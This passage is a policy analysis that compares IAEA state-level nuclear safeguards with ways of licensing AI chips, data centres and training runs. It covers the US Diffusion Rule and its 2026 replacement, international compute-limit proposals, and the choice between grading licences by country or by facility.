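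Each year the department appoints teams to review the evaluations of selected states, and reviewers examine the yearly inspection plans before and after staff carry them out. The department also conducted two internal quality audits in the year to June 2025, though these dealt mainly with how it manages knowledge. Such reviews can reveal when a group departs from the common standards, but they are less likely to reveal a mistake in the standards themselves, because every group would repeat it.

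### Inspections under the revised method

By mid-2025 the Secretariat had applied the revised method to 45 states, about 60 per cent of those with the broader conclusion. The IAEA expected the average number of field activities per year to stay the same or fall in almost all of them. It expected a limited increase in a few, because the existing inspections would not have met the new performance targets. Staff also shifted attention between places within a country.

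This is the most direct evidence available about the new method, and it counts against the fear that tailoring would lead to many more inspections. But the figures cover planned activities and don't measure the work done during each one, so inspections could become much more or less intensive while the number of visits stayed the same.

The budget may also explain part of the result. The IAEA notes that the small effect was consistent with the need to stay within the department's existing resources. If managers had chosen detection goals that their existing staff could meet, the total would have stayed level whether or not the method was more efficient. The IAEA does not say they did this, but it has not published the goals, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

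The method's gradual introduction allows a better measurement of its effect. In June 2025, about 30 states with the broader conclusion had not yet received a revised plan. Analysts could compare the change in inspector-days in these states with the change over the same years in the 45 states that had received one. If inspector-days fell by 6 per cent in the 45 states and 4 per cent in the other 30, analysts could attribute about two percentage points of the fall to the method, and new cameras or a travel disruption might explain the rest. The comparison would be imperfect, because the Secretariat chose which states to do first and may have started with those where it expected the largest savings.

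### Cost and the growth in material

The IAEA's best-known claim about savings comes from its 2014 document, in which the agency compared each group's share of nuclear material with that group's share of the safeguards budget. The last column below divides the budget share by the material share.

| Group in 2014 | States | Share of material | Share of budget | Budget share for each 1% of material |
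|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% | 0.7% |
| Additional Protocol, no broader conclusion | 54 | About 2% | About 8% | 4% |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 55 | 2% | More than 20% | More than 10% |

The IAEA offered these figures as an example of how state-level approaches had improved efficiency. They show where the money went, but they do not compare the same countries before and after the change. Large nuclear industries would cost less to inspect per tonne of material under almost any system. Inspectors can use a few cameras to watch a pond with a thousand fuel assemblies, while a country with a small research reactor still needs a visit, a country officer and a yearly evaluation. The last group also included Iran, whose enrichment plants needed close attention for reasons unrelated to the planning method.

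The same document says that evaluating all the information about a state had led "in a number of cases" to the discovery of material and activities that the state should have declared. Finding undeclared work is the main purpose of looking at a country as a whole, so even a few such discoveries could justify considerable cost. The IAEA did not say how many there were, or whether a facility-based system with the same information would have missed them.

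The IAEA is under pressure to save money. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, Aparo said that the amount of material under safeguards had grown by 24 per cent since 2010. Inspectors were by then responsible for 1,314 facilities and other locations. Since 1985, the main contributors to the UN system have pressed for budgets that rise only with inflation, and the IAEA has rarely received larger increases. Inspector-days have still tended to rise since 1980, but the number of inspections levelled off in the mid-2000s.

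Some of the work has moved from inspectors to machines. In June 2025 the Department of Safeguards had about 55,600 items of equipment and software, which had cost more than €259 million. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than the funding it has usually received for this. Replacing inspections with cameras in a country may therefore save the IAEA less money than one would expect from the reduction in inspector-days.

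### A statistical estimate of the savings

A 2024 regression analysis was designed to separate the effect of integrated safeguards from everything else that changes the number of inspections. It used yearly totals from the IAEA's public reports for 1980 to 2022. The main measure was inspector-days. An inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours.

The full model related inspector-days to the amount of nuclear material and the numbers of facilities, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Additional Protocols. It also included three changes that might save work: integrated safeguards, remote data transmission and voluntary contributions from governments. A calendar-year variable accounted for general growth.

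In this model, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer inspector-days a year, a statistically significant result. Each additional state with an Additional Protocol was associated with an increase of similar size. One interpretation is that the Protocol creates extra work for several years, until the IAEA can draw the broader conclusion, and that lighter inspections then offset the extra work.

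It is believable that integrated safeguards reduce inspections, but not by 176 inspector-days per state each year. The IAEA applied integrated safeguards in 69 states in 2022, so the total saving would be more than 12,000 inspector-days a year, when inspectors spent only about 15,000 days in the field in 2021. Xerri and Nackaerts estimated in 2004 that integrated safeguards would save about 5 per cent of inspector-days overall, and about 20 per cent at reactors and plants making low-enriched fuel. The 69 states also include some, such as the Holy See and Palau, where inspectors never spent 176 days a year.

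The estimate for the Protocol has the same problem. About twice as many states have a Protocol as are under integrated safeguards. If each Protocol added as many inspection days as each move to integrated safeguards removed, the two reforms together would have increased the total by about 12,000 days a year.

The likely cause is that the data contain only about four decades of yearly totals, and most of the quantities in the model grew over the same period. This makes it hard to separate their effects with a regression. National figures would help, because the Protocol and integrated safeguards began at different times in different countries, but the public totals combine all countries.

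Other results from the analysis support this caution. When the analysis counted inspections instead of inspector-days, the effect of integrated safeguards was no longer significant in the full model. It reappeared, at about ten fewer inspections per state, only when the model left out the growth in material, facilities and Protocols. More remote data streams were associated with more inspector-days, although the IAEA calculated that remote monitoring saved about 277 inspector-days in 2010. Voluntary contributions had almost no measurable effect.

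The regression is still useful evidence that integrated safeguards reduce work in the field. It is much weaker evidence about the state-level concept, because until 2014 the plans for those states were mostly adjusted versions of the Safeguards Criteria. Inspector-days also exclude the work of analysts in Vienna, who do more when planning depends on satellite images and published research.

### Why the figures do not answer the charge of discrimination

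Even an accurate measure of savings would not show whether the IAEA treats countries evenly. An inspectorate could cut its total work by 10 per cent while giving all of the reductions to its favourites. The statement that inspections stayed level or fell in "almost all" of the 45 states has the same weakness, because the IAEA does not name the few where they rose. Those states may have had the shortest acquisition paths or governments that IAEA staff found difficult.

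Nearly all of the figures also come from the IAEA, whose fairness is in question. Bytchkov and Cooley wrote that nobody had independently assessed the effectiveness and efficiency of state-level approaches, and that the yearly safeguards report contained too little detail for governments to judge either. Even the regression depends on the IAEA's totals. The agency decides what to count and which groups to combine, though there is no sign that it falsifies the totals.

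And the revised method has so far reached only countries with the broader conclusion, so good results there are weak evidence about the rest.

### Comparing matched facilities

A stronger test would compare similar facilities in different countries. An independent team with access to confidential files could start with power reactors, because many countries have them and the designs are fairly standard. The team would try to match each reactor with one abroad that has the same design, a similar stock of spent fuel and a similar refuelling schedule, in a country with the same type of safeguards agreement and yearly IAEA conclusion.

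The team would then record the planned number of visits, the planned sample sizes and the inspector-days actually used over several years. The plans matter because the number of random inspections varies by chance. If two reactors each have a planned average of one random visit a year, one could easily receive three visits in five years and the other seven, even though the IAEA treated them identically.

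Some differences would have good explanations, such as a country having a reprocessing plant or refusing remote monitoring. The team would check whether staff had recorded the reason at the time and whether they had given it the same weight elsewhere. Any difference left after these adjustments would count as unexplained.

To look for political bias, the team would divide the countries into two groups before opening the files, for example by how often they vote with the United States at the United Nations. Suppose it had 20 pairs of reactors, with one from each group in every pair. If the IAEA treated both groups alike, either reactor in a pair would be equally likely to have the larger unexplained workload. The less friendly group's reactor would then have it in 15 or more pairs only about 2 per cent of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of a pattern. A result of 13 or more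 would occur about 13 per cent of the time and would be weak evidence.

This calculation holds only if the twenty pairs come from close to 40 countries, because one state evaluation group plans for all the reactors in a country. Far fewer countries than that have power reactors, so the team would also need to include research reactors and fuel plants, which are harder to match. The test could therefore detect a large, general bias, but probably not unfair treatment of a single country.

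Matching by yearly conclusion would also hide any bias in the conclusion, because the team would compare reactors in countries still waiting for it only with each other. The team should separately compare countries with similar nuclear industries whose Protocols took effect at about the same time, looking at how long each waited for the conclusion and what questions delayed it.

The IAEA could let such a team publish the pattern without naming countries or revealing any plan. The team should include experts from governments that have criticised the concept, since a favourable finding from its supporters would persuade few people. The Secretariat is now adapting the revised method for countries without the broader conclusion. If the team recorded inspections there before the new plans took effect, it could also measure how the change affected each country.

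## Country tiers in AI chip rules and licensing proposals

No international body licenses frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. The United States has come closest to sorting countries into tiers for AI. In January 2025 it published export rules under which the number of AI chips a company could buy would have depended largely on where the company was based. It withdrew the rules four months later without enforcing them, so they show how a government might design country tiers but not how well tiers work.

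### What a government can license

A developer makes a frontier model by running a very large calculation, called a training run, on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The run sets the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The developer can then sell access to the model or publish the weights for anyone to download. A government could require a licence at several points in this process.

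| What the licence covers | What the government could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, shipments and numbers installed | Owners can smuggle chips or rent them out remotely |
| Data centres | Size, security and customers | A developer can spread its work over several sites |
| Training runs | Amount of computation, safety precautions | Better software can achieve the same result with less computation |
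| Developers | Ownership, security and safety practices | A company can act through a subsidiary |
| Released models | Test results, who may use the model | Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded |

In 2026 the Trump administration also limited access to two of the most advanced released models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

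A licence is graded by country if its conditions depend on where the data centre is or where its owner is headquartered. It is graded by facility if its conditions depend on features of the data centre, such as its size, security or customers, and by training run if they depend on how much computation the developer plans to use.

If a German company and a Polish company each wanted to build a data centre at home with 60,000 advanced chips and identical security, a licence graded by facility would treat them alike. Under the American rules of January 2025, however, the German company could have bought its chips without a licence. The Polish company would have needed one, and its order would have exceeded the limit for all of Poland unless the company obtained a special authorisation.

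### The three country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that controls exports, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule applied to advanced chips made almost anywhere, because American export law also covers foreign products made with certain American technology. It required a licence for every destination but exempted favoured countries.

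| Group | Countries | Treatment of large chip orders |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No licence needed |
| Middle | Most other countries, including Poland, India, Israel, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | Licence needed; BIS would normally approve it until the country reached its cap, then refuse |
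| Bottom | China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo | Licence needed; BIS would normally refuse |

A company's treatment depended on its home country as well as the location of its data centre. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany would have faced the same presumption of refusal as its parent. A Polish company building in Germany could not have used the exemption for the top group either, although BIS would normally have approved its licence.

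According to the White House (2025), the 18 favoured places protected technology well and had technology sectors that suited American security and foreign policy interests. A government could try to meet the first requirement by tightening its export controls, but Washington decided whether it suited American foreign policy. The IAEA, by contrast, officially excludes political considerations from its state-specific factors.

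### Caps and company authorisations

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The White House converted the caps into numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most commonly used for AI.

| Allowance | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of advanced GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
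| Each middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after an agreement with the United States | Up to 1,580 million | Up to 100,000 |
| Each company with a national authorisation, per country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Every country in the middle group had the same basic cap, regardless of how much computing it might reasonably need. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic allowance as Malta, with about half a million.

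Companies that BIS had approved in advance as "validated end users" were exempt from the country cap. A company from the top group could apply for universal status, which let it build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each shipment. It could keep no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore have placed up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle-group countries and up to 70,000 in any one of them.

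National status was open to companies from the top and middle groups, and it covered one country at a time. The allowance grew from about 40,000 GPUs in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS said in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips for companies with either status would not count towards the country's cap.

The 50,000-chip cap therefore applied only to companies without an authorisation. Poland could have hosted 440,000 chips in all: 50,000 under the cap, 320,000 belonging to one nationally authorised company and 70,000 belonging to the American company in the example. But BIS would have had to approve the companies, and it could have revoked a company's national status if either government ended the agreement between the two countries.

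### Security conditions

The conditions for validated end users were much closer to a licence graded by facility. Data centres had to meet a demanding American standard for government cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

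Companies also had to show that they had no ties to the Chinese military and had removed certain Chinese equipment from their supply chains. Twice a year they had to report how many chips they had at each facility. A company applying for national status had to explain how it would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby.

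The rule also set graded limits on training runs and models. Validated end users needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the top group of countries. They could adjust an existing model there without permission if this took no more than 25 per cent of the computation used for the original training. BIS also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of advanced models. It exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best openly published one, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anybody can download. This threshold would have risen as open models improved.

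Most of the strict conditions on data centres applied only to companies that needed an authorisation. A German company buying chips for use in Germany had to sign a certificate promising not to pass them on improperly, but it did not have to hire guards or remove windows to qualify for the exemption. So an authorised company's data centre in Warsaw could have been more secure than a German one and still have faced tighter limits on its chips. The rules relied on a country's membership of the top group instead of an inspection of each building. This saved effort, but it could lead regulators to overestimate or underestimate the security of a particular data centre.

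### Objections from the middle group and from companies

Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, complained that Washington had not told Poland about the restrictions in advance. In PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*, he called Poland a "loyal ally" and said its place on the list was unjustified. The Polish Institute of International Affairs warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that countries in the middle group might have to import the most advanced models instead of developing their own.

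The rule also divided the European Union, with ten member states in the top group and 17 in the middle one. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports that members of the parliament saw this as a serious challenge to the single market, where goods normally move freely. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, from two members of the European Commission, argues that the EU is an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

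Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards and drop the country caps. It argued in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that customers in the middle group of countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not be sure of buying American computing capacity in the future. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, raised the related concern that those countries would have a reason to build on openly published models, many of them Chinese. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret and said it would do nothing for American security.

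Both companies stood to lose sales, but Microsoft's proposal deserves attention because it accepted costly obligations. It would have made the licence depend on whether a data centre was secure, which was the government's stated concern. But a secure building doesn't protect chips from the host government, so the country also matters if its government might seize them or help China obtain them.

In response to concerns about ordinary users, the White House said that most orders were small enough to need no licence. This was a fair answer for universities and hospitals, but it did little to help countries in the middle group that hoped to become major locations for data centres. CSIS gave the example of Malaysia, which had been on course to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026.

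### Withdrawal and the gap that followed

Companies were due to begin complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage the rule would have done to relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

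BIS promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule but did not publish one for 18 months. In the meantime, some in the industry were unsure which requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire advanced chips without licences. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance stating that companies headquartered in China still needed licences, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

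From 15 January 2026, BIS would consider some chip exports to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case under strict conditions instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Under a separate scheme, the American AI Exports Program, the Department of Commerce invited proposals from April to June 2026 and aimed to decide on each within 60 days of receiving a complete version (Federal Register, 2026).

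### The November 2026 rule

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country caps and controls on model weights. Its main new restriction concerns overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Export controls had long covered chips shipped to China, but a company there could use the same chips over the internet if the chips were in another country. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent this.

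An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts this threshold at 12 million TPP. That is about 760 advanced GPUs at the conversion rate implied by the Diffusion Rule's figures.

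The threshold applies to data centres that operate together as well as to single sites, so an operator cannot avoid it by supplying 500 GPUs from each of two linked buildings. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Operators that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

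The same rule brought back a small tier of countries. Advanced chips now need a licence for export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have an above-normal risk of diversion. Chips for companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The US Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

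The table compares three invented data centres, each belonging to a local company with 10,000 advanced GPUs.

| Data centre | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In Poland, with only Polish customers | Licence needed, within Poland's cap | No licence needed |
| In Poland, renting 1,000 GPUs to a Chinese company | Licence needed, within Poland's cap | Licence needed because of the customer |
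| In Malaysia, with only Malaysian customers | Licence needed, within Malaysia's cap | Licence needed because of the country |

The new rule treats most of the former middle group better, because a country's data centres need a licence only if there is a specific reason for concern. But the reason still often involves a country, through either the customer's nationality (second row) or the reputation of the place where the chips will be (third row). Malaysian companies with no Chinese customers may object for much the same reason that Poland did in 2025. But their government knows what the concern is and could try to reduce it by policing its chip imports more strictly.

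### International proposals

American export rules depend on one government's control of a supply chain, and other governments have no vote on them. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international arrangements for AI, often modelled on the IAEA. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also supported the idea of a similar organisation for AI in 2023. The IAEA is a loose model for licensing, because it verifies how states use nuclear material, while national regulators license the reactors.

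In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues introduced the idea of certifying jurisdictions, which is the closest proposal to grading by country. An international organisation would set minimum standards for AI regulation and check whether each country had adopted and enforced them. Each country's own regulator would license its companies. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling those countries chips.

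Certification would treat companies differently by country, as the Diffusion Rule did, but any country could earn certification by meeting a common standard. A Polish government that failed could ask which requirement it had missed. The results would depend heavily on who judged enforcement, since two countries can pass the same law and enforce it very differently.

Other proposals would limit the technology directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a treaty that would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. The draft borrows some principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, published a more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature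 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This agreement would limit the computation used in training runs and track chips to verify compliance. The institute describes many of its numerical thresholds as guesses that need further study.

| Proposal | What it would grade | Would treatment differ by country? |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A country's regulation of AI | Yes, between certified and uncertified countries |
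| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | AI systems, by the computation used to develop them | No, one cap for all |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Training runs, by computation, with chips tracked | The limits would be common, but inspection details might vary |

To enforce a common limit, inspectors would have to find the training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways to do this when a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. It warns that two technical trends could make verification much harder. Better algorithms could let a developer reach a dangerous capability with less computation than the treaty allows. Developers could also distribute one run over many sites. If a run were split equally among ten data centres, each would do a tenth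 of the work, and an inspector who checked only one might see nothing above the limit.

Any agreement might also end while its members still had the chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent. That treaty had detailed verification rules, a 15-year term and a right to withdraw with six months' notice. The United States and Russia extended a later treaty, New START, by five years only days before it was due to expire in February 2021, but Russia suspended its participation two years later. A country with a large stock of chips could resume training quickly after leaving an AI agreement, so each country's chip count would matter even if the agreement limited only training runs.

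None of these proposals appears to discuss the state-level concept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft comes closest when it suggests leaving some details out of the main agreement, as the NPT left each country to settle the specifics of inspections with the IAEA. But this suggestion is about which documents should contain the rules, and does not address whether inspectors should check the same kind of data centre more often in one country than in another.

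## Grading AI licences by country or by facility

Any body that inspected AI data centres in many countries would have to choose, as the IAEA did, between giving every data centre of a certain size the same checks and doing more checking in some countries than in others. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes the IAEA's move towards state-level approaches, but no international AI inspectorate exists to test either method. Arguments about which would suit AI are therefore mostly inferred from nuclear practice, with some evidence from the American chip rules.

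### The case for grading by country

An inspector who visits only licensed data centres will not find an unlicensed one. Suppose a country has imported 60,000 advanced chips and the operators of its licensed data centres declare 40,000. Every licensed site could pass its inspection while the other 20,000 chips ran in a warehouse. Finding the gap requires comparing the country's imports with its declarations, much as IAEA analysts compare a uranium shipment with the buyer's report of receiving it.

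Officials have already had to make such comparisons. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly channelled Nvidia chips worth more than $7.5 billion to Chinese companies, though it denies wrongdoing. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Indonesian officials raided the company's local subsidiary and found server racks without their GPUs, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there. An inspector unaware of the shipments might have seen only a half-empty data centre.

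Grading by country can also take weak regulators into account. Two governments may issue identical licences even though one has fifty engineers to enforce them and the other has two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this uneven capacity among the problems of governing AI across borders, along with companies that relocate to avoid stricter rules. An international inspectorate could send more of its own staff to countries whose regulators are understaffed.

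Country grading can also catch training runs that a developer has split over several sites, as its supporters might point out, but only if all the sites are in the same country. The American rule of November 2026 addresses split runs more directly by counting linked data centres as a single site, wherever they are.

### The case for grading by facility

If a common facility rule bases a company's obligations on the number of chips, the security of the building and the customers, the company can work them out and budget for them before it builds. Country factors make this harder, because a government's standing may change after construction begins. A day after the November rule was announced, Ang found data centre operators in Southeast Asia still trying to work out what it meant for them.

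Governments could check for unequal treatment by comparing numbers of chips and visits, much as the Safeguards Criteria let them compare simple numbers. An official who wanted to burden a rival's data centres would have to break the rule or tighten it for everyone, including companies at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since a chemical plant's duties under it depend largely on which listed chemicals the plant handles and in what quantities.

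Facility grading also suits AI better than nuclear power in one respect. The danger from a reactor's spent fuel depends on whether the country could reprocess it, so the IAEA has a technical reason to treat identical reactors differently. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips can carry out a whole training run by itself, and the developer can supply the necessary data, software and skilled engineers from abroad. The host country's industrial capability therefore matters much less than it does for a reactor, although its government's honesty and its regulator's quality still matter.

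### The nuclear steps and their AI counterparts

The table sets out, by inference, what an AI inspectorate would need if it copied the IAEA's method.

| Nuclear step | Possible counterpart in AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inventory of nuclear material | Register of chips and a log of what they compute | The company controls the log |
| Length of an acquisition path | Time needed to train a model of a certain capability | Rented chips and better software change it quickly |
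| Closed list of state-specific factors | Published list of facts about a country's regulator and chip imports | Some facts partly reflect alliances |
| Additional Protocol | Agreement to declare chip orders and admit inspectors to unlicensed sites | The most important countries may decline it |
| Broader conclusion and lighter inspections | Fewer checks after a record of clean findings | A training run can finish between two yearly findings |

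Nuclear safeguards rest on declared inventories, for which AI has only a partial equivalent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA's strength comes from physical verification, such as counting centrifuges and measuring isotopes, and that AI capabilities have no counterpart to this. An inspector can weigh plutonium without being able to build a bomb, but has to be about as capable as the company under inspection to judge what a model can do.

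Chips avoid part of this problem because inspectors can count them. But a company can switch the same chip from serving customers to training a new model within a day, so inspectors also need to know how the company uses it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database recording the chip-hours and purpose of every computing job. They consider their basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

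### Path length in chips and days

Chip counts do allow a rough version of path length. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and spends 40 per cent of its capacity on useful work. For a training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold that California's AI safety law SB 53 uses, 100,000 such chips would need:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

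| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 6 days |
| 6,000 | 16 months | 48 days |
| 2,000 | 4 years | 5 months |

On the IAEA's scale, a country with 2,000 chips would have a medium-term path to 10^26 operations, and a country with 100,000 would have a near-term one. At a company with 100,000 chips, a 6 per cent auditing error would leave inspectors unable to account for work equivalent to that of 6,000 chips, enough for a hidden run of 10^25 operations in about seven weeks (third row).

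A ranking of this kind gives wrong results when companies rent computing abroad. Suppose country P has only 2,000 chips at home, but one of its companies rents 50,000 in country Q. A ranking by domestic chips would put P four years from a 10^26 run, although its company could finish one in 58 days. It would also mark Q as a near-term risk, even if no company from Q was training anything. Renting chips abroad is already common practice. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies train models on advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

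It would be hard to assign rented chips to the customer's home country instead, because rental contracts may last only weeks and a customer can rent through a subsidiary. The data centre's operator has the contracts and usage records, so inspectors would do better to start with the operator than with national totals.

More efficient training is a separate problem, because it shortens every path even if nobody buys another chip. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on a 10^26 threshold could miss fairly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold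 of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believed it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

The disclosure alarmed some people who had hoped to verify agreements by watching large data centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, called it bad news for such agreements, because developers might soon be able to train dangerous models on computing that nobody monitors. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that training methods new in 2026 had about the same effect as tripling the computation. If he is right, the country with 2,000 chips could now do in 16 months what used to take it four years, and its path would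 move from medium term to near term.

The IAEA has not faced a similar problem. Its significant quantity of plutonium has been 8 kg since the 1970s, and inspectors can compare results over decades. An AI inspectorate would have to revise its main threshold every year or two, and each revision could lead governments to suspect that someone had chosen the new figure to catch a particular country.

A measure of the model itself might last longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

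### Factors, voluntary access and lighter checks

A closed list of country factors would be fairly easy to write. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses yes-or-no indicators to grade AI governance from S (highest) to D. In its agent category, for example, tier B requires specific policy arrangements for AI agents. Tier A also requires regulatory action and rules on either permissions or human oversight. A government in tier B could see what it lacked, whereas a state waiting for the IAEA's broader conclusion usually cannot.

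Published indicators can still favour well-connected countries. The same work includes indicators for whether a government has signed an AI cooperation arrangement or joint statement with another country, and whether it has taken part in joint investigations. These are reasonable signs that a regulator can pursue a company across borders. But a government with few allies will find it harder to get anyone to sign, however competent its regulator is. If inspectors used such indicators to decide how often to visit, they would partly be judging countries by their alliances, even if every answer was accurate.

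An AI counterpart to the Additional Protocol would require governments to declare chip imports, large power connections and planned data centres, and to admit inspectors to unlicensed sites. The IAEA's experience suggests negotiating these powers at the start. It added its own version after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, had to ask each state separately to accept it, and still lacks those powers in Brazil, Argentina and Egypt. Fewer governments might join an AI agreement that included such powers in its main text, but all those that joined would have accepted the same access.

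The lighter regime that countries can earn would transfer least well to AI. The IAEA's longer inspection interval for spent fuel relies on the time a country would need to build a reprocessing plant. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs no such extra step, and could complete twelve runs of 10^26 operations between one yearly finding and the next. A good record could justify less paperwork or fewer visits to small sites, but it would not lengthen the 29 days a large site needs to complete a run.

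### Who would write the factors

The United States and China lead in AI, so they would probably have the most influence over the list of factors and might exempt themselves from inspections, as the NPT largely exempts the five nuclear-weapon states. The exemption would do more damage in AI. The NPT was meant to stop more countries from acquiring a weapon that five already had, so inspecting other countries could serve its main purpose. If the danger in AI comes from the most capable new models, an inspectorate that exempted the countries where companies train most of them would miss most of the danger.

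It also could not easily keep politics out of the factors. The Diffusion Rule openly took American foreign policy into account when it sorted countries. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November 2026 rule, although BIS is the agency with the technical staff. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A national government is entitled to run its export policy this way, but a country on the resulting list has little reason to regard its place there as a technical finding.

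The rule also took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, and public comments were open for 60 days afterwards, according to Morrison Foerster. The IAEA's 2012 dispute began in much the same way, when governments heard about procedures that staff had already adopted.

### What governments have said about unequal controls

China has objected to each round of American controls in similar terms. In January 2025 its commerce ministry said the Diffusion Rule hindered third parties' normal trade with China (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025)). After the November 2026 rule, the foreign ministry spoke of "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures (Global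 Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

China also opposed an American order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's reply that these companies provide safe and reliable services. The order grades suppliers by country alone, so a Chinese company could not become exempt by passing a security test.

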